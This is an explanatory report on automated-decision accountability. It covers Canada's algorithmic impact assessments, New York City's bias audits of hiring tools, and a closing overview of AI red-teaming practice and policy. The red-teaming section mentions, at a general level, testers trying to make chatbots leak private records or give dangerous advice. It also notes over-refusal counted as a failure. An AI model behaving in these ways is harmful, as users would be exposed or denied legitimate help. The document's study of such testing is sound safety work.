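*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on the Secretariat's data and AI policy team, counted only five published assessments since the directive took effect in April 2019. They offered several explanations: the directive covered only systems from after April 2020, the pandemic had drawn staff away, and many institutions may not have known about the rule. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the directive, although the possible sanctions include financial penalties for individuals.

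By August 2024 the total had reached 22, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. Nearly half covered systems at the immigration department. Departments have published more since then. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes an August 2025 assessment of facial recognition for passports and an assessment of a border agency's remote reporting app. The agency first released the app's assessment in November 2024, and the record changed in February 2026.

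It is harder to say how many assessments there should be. In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems across federal institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions. Dividing 22 assessments by 409 systems gives about 5%, but that figure is not a compliance rate. The two counts are more than a year apart, and the register includes systems that departments are still exploring or developing, which don't yet need a published assessment (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Many others have nothing to do with administrative decisions.

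Counting only the systems that the public uses directly would also be wrong, because an internal tool can still fall under the directive. Das and colleagues found that departments deploy 86% of the registered systems internally. For example, an officer who uses software to sort visa applications is an internal user, but the software still affects the applicants. Calculating a true compliance rate would require a list of systems in production that make or support administrative decisions, including simple rule-based ones that may not count as AI. Without such a list, the record shows that departments issue more assessments than they used to, but not how many required assessments are missing.

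Some evidence suggests that the content of the assessments has improved. Deshaies told Kaye that early assessments often came from IT departments, whose staff may have known little about law or human rights, and that later ones drew on more kinds of expertise. He helps run the process, so he isn't a neutral judge. He also acknowledged that quality varies and that departments don't have to work with his team.

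The best evidence of use comes from immigration lawyers. Will Tao, who represents immigrants and refugees and has criticised the process, told Kaye that he was surprised by the documents released with an assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications. They included an analysis of the tool's effects by gender and age, the kind of analysis lawyers had previously requested with little success. Lawyers learned from it that an applicant's travel history and country of origin, among other things, affected how the tool categorised the application. The assessments are the main public source of information for people whose clients face these systems, but Kaye reports no change to the tool itself.

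### What the government's reviews changed

The directive originally required a review every six months, which proved too frequent, and the interval is now two years. The first review mainly clarified the rules, and the second led to written guidance. The third, in 2022–23, changed much more. Journalists had revealed that departments were using AI in hiring, but the directive covered only services to the public, so it didn't protect federal employees or job applicants. Bitar and colleagues therefore recommended extending it to internal services. They also found that it required tests for bias in the data but not in the model, and that it was unclear about when a department had to publish its assessment.

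The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced the resulting changes. Since April 2023, the directive has covered decisions about employees, and departments have had to test models as well as data. They must publish the assessment and the expert review before launch. The government also added questions about the reasons for automating to the questionnaire, because the earlier version had let departments assume automation was needed.

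The Secretariat turned to enforcement in its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which proposed that a senior official approve every assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system. Another proposal would have defined unacceptable uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime.

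One proposal would instead reduce transparency. The directive had required departments to release the source code of systems they owned, with exceptions for sensitive ones. The Secretariat wanted to drop this requirement for administrative consistency, because the government no longer required the release of any other code. Dropping it would remove one of the few ways for an outsider to check a department's answers.

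The Treasury Board published the amended directive in June 2025. The May 2026 guidance calls for departments to approve as well as update their assessments and refers to a second reporting duty, so at least part of the enforcement plan seems to have survived. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, in The Button Newsletter, a consultancy's publication, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for departments to bring existing systems into line. The annual overview, if it appears, could supply the compliance figures missing since 2019.

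The register may help too. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* records a public consultation on it from January to March 2026. Under the plan, a second version of the register is due by the end of 2026, with details of how departments trained their models and what they did about bias. Das and colleagues argue that the first version makes AI look like reliable office equipment and leaves out the human judgement involved in using it, which gives the public "visibility without contestability".

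### Laws and proposals elsewhere

Canada has been less successful at extending such duties to companies. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have made businesses assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems. Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues note that the bill did not survive the dissolution of Parliament before the 2025 election.

In the United States, the Algorithmic Accountability Act would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to make large companies assess automated systems used for important decisions. Its sponsors introduced it in 2019, 2022 and 2023, but neither chamber voted on any of those versions. They reintroduced it in 2025, and that version will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

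Colorado's legislature passed an AI law in May 2024 that required companies to assess high-risk systems every year and after any substantial change, with a penalty for failing to comply. The law covered decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies would have kept the assessments in their own files and shown them to the state's attorney general on request, with no duty to publish them. In August 2025, legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, so the law produced no compulsory assessments in its first two years.

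The EU narrowed its impact assessment requirement during negotiations. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted almost every organisation using a high-risk AI system to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and to seek the views of affected groups. Article 27 of the final AI Act applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who it may affect, what harms are likely, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a national authority of the result.

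The final law does not make Parliament's consultation requirement binding. Public authorities must enter a summary of the assessment in an EU database, but entries on policing and migration are not public. Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 27, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the uses that article covers.

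The Dutch government took a different approach after a scandal in which its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. In 2021 the interior ministry published a human rights assessment that researchers at Utrecht University designed. A team from different professions works through questions about why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data it uses, how staff will act on its output and which rights it may infringe. The assessment doesn't produce a score. In 2022 parliament passed a motion calling for the assessment to be compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to make decisions about people. But the motion wasn't legally binding, and a 2024 evaluation drew on only 15 completed assessments.

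In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, produced the most participatory design, for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans from the English health service. Companies and researchers who wanted the scans would first write their own assessment. They would then discuss it at a workshop with patients and members of the public, and revise it before a committee decided whether to grant access. The final version would be public. The health service endorsed the design by agreeing to a trial. But the sanction was refusing access to this one platform's data, so the assessment could become routine only if the platform came into routine use.

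The Ada Lovelace and Dutch designs both rely on discussion, which takes more staff time than a questionnaire and produces no score that a rule can refer to. Canada's score is crude, but it lets the directive state exactly when a human must decide or a minister's department must seek approval. The failures in Washington and the delays in Colorado and Brussels have a different cause. Those laws would have imposed duties on companies that could lobby against them, while Canada's Treasury Board was regulating departments already under its authority.

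### Whether Canada's form is what AI Now proposed

Canada's assessment includes AI Now's first demand, self-assessment, and part of two others, public notice and outside access. Departments give public notice before a system goes live, but by then they may have spent years building it or signed a contract to buy it. AI Now wanted notice before the purchase. Experts review systems at Levels II to IV, but the department chooses the reviewer, and the work lasts one to three months. AI Now wanted access for independent researchers who could return to the system later.

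The right to challenge is narrower too. A person who is refused a benefit can appeal through any existing route, and must be told what those routes are. The directive provides no separate way to contest a careless assessment or the decision to automate.

Departments are not required to seek public comment. The questionnaire includes a question about whether the department has consulted people outside government, such as the general public, clients, trade unions and Indigenous organisations. But the consultation questions carry only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. The other 67 exceed the 62 needed for the full 15% deduction, so a department can earn it without consulting anyone inside or outside government. In the benefit example, the department could automate the final decision without having consulted any applicants.

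There is a reasonable case for the Canadian version. AI Now relied on outsiders to use assessments to pressure agencies, which works only if someone has the time and money to read them. Canada's directive attaches duties to the assessment score, and these apply even if no journalist or lawyer reads the assessment. A public comment period for every sorting tool might also attract few comments and give departments another reason to argue that their systems are out of scope.

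Even so, the form is better described as a way to classify risk, with compulsory disclosure. In practice it resembles a privacy assessment that the public can read. It lacks the feature that made environmental assessment powerful, which was the chance for opponents to intervene before the decision. Departments could provide some of that chance by publishing the questionnaire they already complete at the start of the design phase, when comments could still change the system. At present they have to publish only the version they complete before launch.

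## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City requires private employers to hire an outsider to test their hiring software, whereas Canada's directive lets government departments assess their own systems. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, prohibits employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless the tool has had a bias audit, which tests whether its outcomes differ between groups. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require such audits of commercial systems.

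### What an employer has to do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes the detailed rules and enforces the law. Its guidance for employers, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), describes three main duties:

- Audit: an independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year.
- Publication: the employer posts a summary of the latest results on the jobs section of its website, or links to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.
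- Notice: at least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer tells candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

The notice must also explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as disability laws. Apart from such accommodations, the employer doesn't have to offer candidates an alternative to the tool.

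Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If each day counts as a single violation, a year of non-compliance would cost at most $547,500.

The auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial interest in either company, or have helped build or distribute the tool. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may have its tool independently audited and give the results to its customers, but those employers remain responsible for compliance.

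Local Law 144 also has no pass mark. It specifies what the auditor must calculate, but an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under the city's own anti-discrimination law.

### How the final rules narrowed the law

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretionary decisions. In April 2023 the department's final rules gave those words a narrow meaning. A tool that produces a score, tag or ranking is covered only if the employer does one of three things:

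- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- lets the output overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its hiring decision, and an interview and a written test 30% each. The law covers the tool because the score counts for more than either of the other criteria. If the employer weights all three equally, it can use the same software without an audit. Applicants have no way of knowing which weights the employer uses.

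The rules don't cover software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job. They cover only tools that use machine learning or a similar technique to make a prediction or classification. Canada's directive doesn't limit the type of technology.

Lawyers told ION Analytics (*NYC AI Audit Law*) that some clients put their audits aside after seeing the changed definition in the final rules, because they thought their staff were involved enough in the decisions that it did not cover their tools. Some of these employers may have been right. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues studied the public comments on the draft rules and concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

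### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. For hiring tools, the law therefore requires the breakdown by group that the 2019 model card proposal recommended but few model cards contain.

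Some tools decide who advances. Others only give each candidate a score, in which case the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the sample. Here is an invented example with 200 men and 150 women:

| Measure | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool selects the person to advance | 100 (50%) | 66 (44%) | 0.88 |
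| The person scores above the median | 108 (54%) | 67 (45%) | 0.83 |
| The person is among the 35 highest scorers | 26 (13%) | 9 (6%) | 0.46 |

In the first row, the women's ratio is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88. Men are the most-selected group, so their ratio is 1.

American employers usually compare such figures with the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the first row, the women's ratio would fall below 0.8 if fewer than 60 of them advanced. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces civil rights law at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio just above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer discriminated. The rule doesn't appear in Local Law 144, although the law uses the same calculation.

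### What the ratio leaves out

The required audit does not include the third row of the table. An employer with 35 interview slots might invite only the 35 highest scorers, which would make women less than half as likely as men to get an interview. The published ratio would still be 0.83, because the rules require auditors to measure scoring tools at the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises this choice because employers set their own cut-offs, which are seldom at the median.

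An impact ratio also can't show validity, meaning whether the people a tool prefers would do the job better. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, but its ratios would tend to be close to 1 in large groups. A low ratio could come from a requirement that is necessary for the job.

Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to test for bias by age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023 the EEOC settled what Wright and colleagues describe as the first case of algorithmic hiring bias, for $365,000. The software had automatically rejected older applicants, and an audit under Local Law 144 could have missed that bias.

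Auditors can also leave some racial groups out of the results. They may exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often affects Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. The exclusion has a statistical reason, since a ratio based on five people means little, but employers don't have to report on these groups in any other way.

A larger problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the rules forbid auditors from guessing. Suppose that another 30 people applied in the first row of the table without giving their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 66 / 180, or 37%, and their ratio would be 0.73. If the tool selected all 30, the rate would be 96 / 180, or 53%, and the ratio would be 1.07. The true ratio could therefore be above or below four-fifths, even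 though the reported ratio is 0.88.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for published audits that disclosed how many people had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios would be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

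### Checking 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested how much an ordinary applicant could find. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

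| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students found the search frustrating because employers put the documents in page footers, FAQs and long pages of legal notices. Some employers stated publicly that they did not use such tools, or did not rely on them alone. One posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

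The sample was not typical of the city's employers. Most of the companies had hired Cornell graduates or were popular internship providers, and the list also included employers already known to have posted an audit. Including them probably raised the 5% figure somewhat. But the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email.

The study found no published audit for 95% of employers, but it doesn't show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit may not use a covered tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is out of scope. It may never have heard of the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it chose not to publish, or that it published where nobody could find it. Some of these cases are violations and others are legal, but outsiders can't tell which. Wright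 and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

It isn't known how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, so the share of those employers that published an audit report can't be calculated. With 18 reports, the share would be 90% if 20 employers used such tools and 9% if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Another company reported that it used such tools elsewhere but that, to comply, it had stopped using them for jobs in New York. This is an example of effect, the highest level of adoption, but it doesn't show whether hiring in the city became fairer.

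Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by what it does. Any system that turns applicant data into a score or ranking would need an audit, no matter how much weight the employer gave its output. They also want employers to submit their audits to a central public collection. The collection alone would make audits easier to find but wouldn't show which employers should have had one.

### Whether employers hide bad results

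Without duplicates, the 18 reports came down to 13, which contained 386 impact ratios. Only nine of those ratios were below 0.8. Either hiring software in New York rarely produces large disparities, or employers with bad results tend not to publish them.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

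An employer might have good reason to withhold such a report, because the EEOC or rejected applicants could use it as evidence. Wright and colleagues argue that a federal lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. The $365,000 settlement they cite is less than the theoretical maximum fine for a year, but their argument still holds if the city almost never fines anyone.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a larger set of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They counted the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with nine in 386 because the two studies counted different things. A single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparisons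 by sex alone.

So some employers do publish unflattering results. But the collection covers few employers, including only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The researchers could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, even though the law requires an audit every year for as long as the employer uses the tool.

Many of the published audits were also incomplete or wrong. In 86% of them, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, so more than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the definition. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and doesn't seem to have published any "fail" results.

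### What auditors could obtain

Most employers lease their hiring software, and Local Law 144 regulates the employer but not the vendor. An auditor hired by an employer therefore typically has no direct access to the model or its training data. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed often struggled to get the data they thought they needed. They also worried that the law was open enough to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose favourable data. Limited access also hinders audits of frontier developers, but in these hiring audits it affects even the basic calculations.

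Auditors could usually get records of how a tool had treated real applicants, and three quarters of the reports in the collection used such historical data. The rules allow auditors to combine records from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer using it for the first time can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington gave apparently identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue. This is probably legal, but a reader of one company's report may learn very little about how that company hires.

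If there are too few historical records, the auditor can use test data, but the city has set no standards for it. Auditors used test data in about one report in six. Some generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so those scores reveal nothing about the tool.

The rules also leave open what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that an audit could cover the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or part of it. Auditors can do more than the minimum, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who conduct these audits, proposes a fuller set of criteria because mathematical measures of bias can't capture all of its effects. But nearly every published audit covered only the groups that the law required.

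### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. Timko and Schmidt give a more detailed account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCI produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection.

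The department had checked 32 companies and found hardly any problems. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, puts the department's count at one. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly published.

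The 32 companies came from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, where Gerchick works, so all of them had published an audit. The comparison shows that the department missed faults in documents it could read. It does not cover employers that published no audit, where the most serious violations would be.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received only two in two years, according to the same blog post. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool that the employer hasn't disclosed. Complaining was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, most calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

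According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempted it and seldom used the technical experts available to it elsewhere in the city government. Wright and colleagues, by contrast, had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But because the tools are hidden, an agency that waits for complaints would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to clarify how to complain, track complaints properly, review audits more carefully and monitor whether employers repeat the audits each year. It would not commit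 to studying why complaints were so rare, looking for violations that nobody had complained about or fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described his AI strategy as emphasising the enforcement of existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The note advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

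It isn't clear that Local Law 144 has benefited yet. WilmerHale describes the department's early priorities as pricing, subscriptions, algorithmic decisions and worker protection, and no fine for a missing bias audit seems to have become public by early December. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

The federal EEOC, by contrast, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. If the EEOC stops pursuing unequal selection rates, employers may face less legal risk from publishing a low ratio, although applicants could still sue.

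The EEOC also wants to stop collecting companies' yearly reports on the race and sex of their workers, as ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (2026) reported in July. The commissioners voted 2–1 to propose the change, but the law firm Seyfarth notes that the requirement stays in place until the agency issues a final rule. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) relies on the categories in those reports to define the groups that an auditor must compare, so the city may have to write its own list if the reports end.

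## Red-teaming

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm. It leaves much more to the testers than a New York City bias audit, which applies one formula to one kind of software. Red-teamers might try to get a chatbot to reveal private information or help with a crime, or check whether it insults some groups more readily than others. Almost every large AI developer now does some form of red-teaming, but no published guide has become a common standard.

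### From war games to chatbots

By the 1960s the US military had a "red team" that modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, while a "blue team" represented the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea from there to computer security, where a red team works out who might attack a system and what weaknesses they would look for. Red-teaming in this sense is broader than penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a particular system.

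DeepMind and Anthropic had red-teamed language models by 2022. But when ChatGPT appeared that November, few people in AI knew of the practice unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). The paper defines red-teaming as a critical thinking exercise that tests whether a proposed solution suits a complex problem, and argues that AI developers have adopted only part of it because they concentrate on technical flaws in models. But the term has also broadened, since AI red teams also examine what a system tells ordinary users, whereas security teams mainly test whether an intruder can get in.

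Suppose a pharmacy chain is about to launch a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A benchmark would compare the chatbot with its rivals by scoring their answers to the same 500 questions. An audit would check whether the chain had met stated criteria, such as a rule that a pharmacist must approve all advice about children's doses. A red team would choose its questions as it went, so if the chatbot gave an odd answer about one drug, the testers could spend the whole afternoon on that drug.

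This freedom makes the results hard to compare. A team that finds 12 problems may have tested a worse chatbot than a team that finds five, or it may be better at finding problems. A team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the chatbot is safe. Feffer and colleagues also cite a warning from security researchers that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who think it is may share less about a system's vulnerabilities.

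### How an exercise works

The pharmacy would first set the scope. It might ask testers to look for leaks of customers' records and dangerous advice about doses, and forbid them from using real customers' data. It would also need to decide what counts as a failure. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise agreeing on this before testing starts. They write for Scale AI, which sells testing services.

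The choice of testers affects what they find. Feffer and colleagues identified three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, and language models that attack other models. Pharmacists would recognise a dangerous dose that most people would miss, while a crowd might word its questions more as real customers do. A language model can make thousands of attempts overnight.

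Most testers access the model the way an outside programmer would, but developers sometimes give experts a version without its safeguards, which shows what the model could do if those safeguards failed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, recommends simulating real attacks on the whole product. The pharmacy's model, for example, has no customer records to leak on its own, but the finished chatbot may be connected to a database of them.

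The testers record every conversation and the exact version of the chatbot so that someone else can reproduce each failure. They then rate how severe each failure is. Oathout and colleagues score the user's request separately from the model's response and use both scores to judge severity. If the pharmacy's team records 40 failures, perhaps 30 are harmless mistakes, eight need attention and two could kill someone.

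The developer might fix those two by retraining the model, adding a filter or removing a feature. The testers then repeat the original attempts with different wording, since a fix may block only the exact words they used before. They should also ask some ordinary questions, because Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. A chatbot that avoids giving dangerous doses by refusing to discuss children's medicines at all would be safer but much less useful.

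### The White House and DEF CON in 2023

Red-teaming became official policy in the United States within a few months. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Besides publishing reports, they promised to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. The commitments did not specify a red-teaming method.

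In August the public could try it at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Eight developers provided language models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), Alan Mislove of the White House science office called it the first public event of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, including cybersecurity and misinformation, according to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. The organisers also counted more than 165,000 messages (Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*), so the average participant had about eight conversations of ten messages each.

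CyberScoop reported that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safeguards and suggested that building a red-teaming industry would be hard. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time, including those at DEF CON, tended to concentrate on risks where they could succeed quickly. More complicated risks might therefore go untested even in thousands of conversations. The next year, the organisers asked participants to find major flaws in a model instead of one-off failures, as a winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*.

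In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red-teaming eight times. It defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually by dedicated teams that use adversarial methods. Developers of the most powerful models had to give the government their test results, and federal agencies had to write guidelines. Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition left out nearly everything a rule would need, including which risks to test for, who should take part, how to report the findings and what to do about them.

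### What is in force in late 2026

In July 2024, NIST published a generative-AI profile that supplements its risk management framework. The profile recommends red-teaming and describes possible teams, such as experts, members of the public, or people and AI working together. But it is voluntary and does not set a fixed procedure or a pass mark.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report test results but did not withdraw NIST's profile. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

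Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that sell general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in Europe, roughly the most capable models, to carry out adversarial testing and document it. The act gave the European Commission the power to fine them from August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists red-teaming as one of several suitable methods, alongside benchmarks and experiments with human users, so developers have considerable freedom in how they test.

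An international standard could make that duty more precise. In April 2025 ISO/IEC, a joint programme of two standards bodies, registered project 42119-7 on red-teaming. It is meant to cover definitions, planning, methods and reports for all types of AI system. In late August 2026 the German standards body's website still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage (DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). Singapore has proposed a companion standard for generative AI that covers benchmarks and red-teaming, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. The companion standard builds on 42119-7, and ISO/IEC lists it as under development too. ISO/IEC (2025) has already published a general overview of AI testing in the same series.

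### A common practice without a common standard

There is strong evidence that developers do red-teaming. Eight developers offered their models for attack at DEF CON, and Microsoft had red-teamed more than 100 products by early 2025. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents at leading AI labs agreed that labs should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. In July 2026, Microsoft announced an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts to widen its pool of testers (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

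Public exercises have also multiplied. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a NIST pilot in autumn 2024 in which members of the public tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors and a film guide to reveal spoilers. Singapore's government ran another exercise in nine countries and languages to test for cultural bias. CAISI and the security company Gray Swan worked together on a large competition to attack AI agents (CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*). In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its own contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

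These organisations have not settled on one method, and new guides keep appearing. In July 2026 South Korea's science ministry and internet security agency issued a red-teaming guide (Bang, ZDNet Korea, 2026). In October the software security nonprofit OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which has eight phases, from planning to fixing the problems. It is too early to tell how many developers will use the OWASP manual, but there would be less need for new guides if an earlier one had become standard.

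Red-teaming has therefore reached the levels of endorsement and issue, but nobody can measure compliance without a standard that specifies what an exercise must contain. One developer's safety policy, for instance, promises "rigorous testing by internal security teams, supplemented by external experts, to identify weaknesses", which almost any test would fulfil. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 10% for outside checks of its safeguards because the company didn't explain the process, the methods or the expertise required.

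### Comparing the exercises

The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues is the best record of early red-teaming. It compares six exercises: the one at DEF CON and five by companies, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude. Some had a specific aim, such as assessing threats to national security, but more were general searches for "harmful" behaviour. Crowd testers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas companies reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release for two of the exercises.

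Disclosure also varied. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour testers found. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise for others to use, but no organisation published the full cost of its red-teaming. Developers often described their fixes in too little detail for outsiders to judge whether the fixes worked.

Feffer and colleagues also classified 104 research papers by the type of risk tested. Sixty-nine focused on risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 on harms that the team thought everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data. Fourteen covered both types, and two covered neither.

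A red team can consist of the developer's own engineers. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, including company staff, contractors, product managers and academics. Only two worked for independent red-teaming companies, though the sample is too small to show what is typical.

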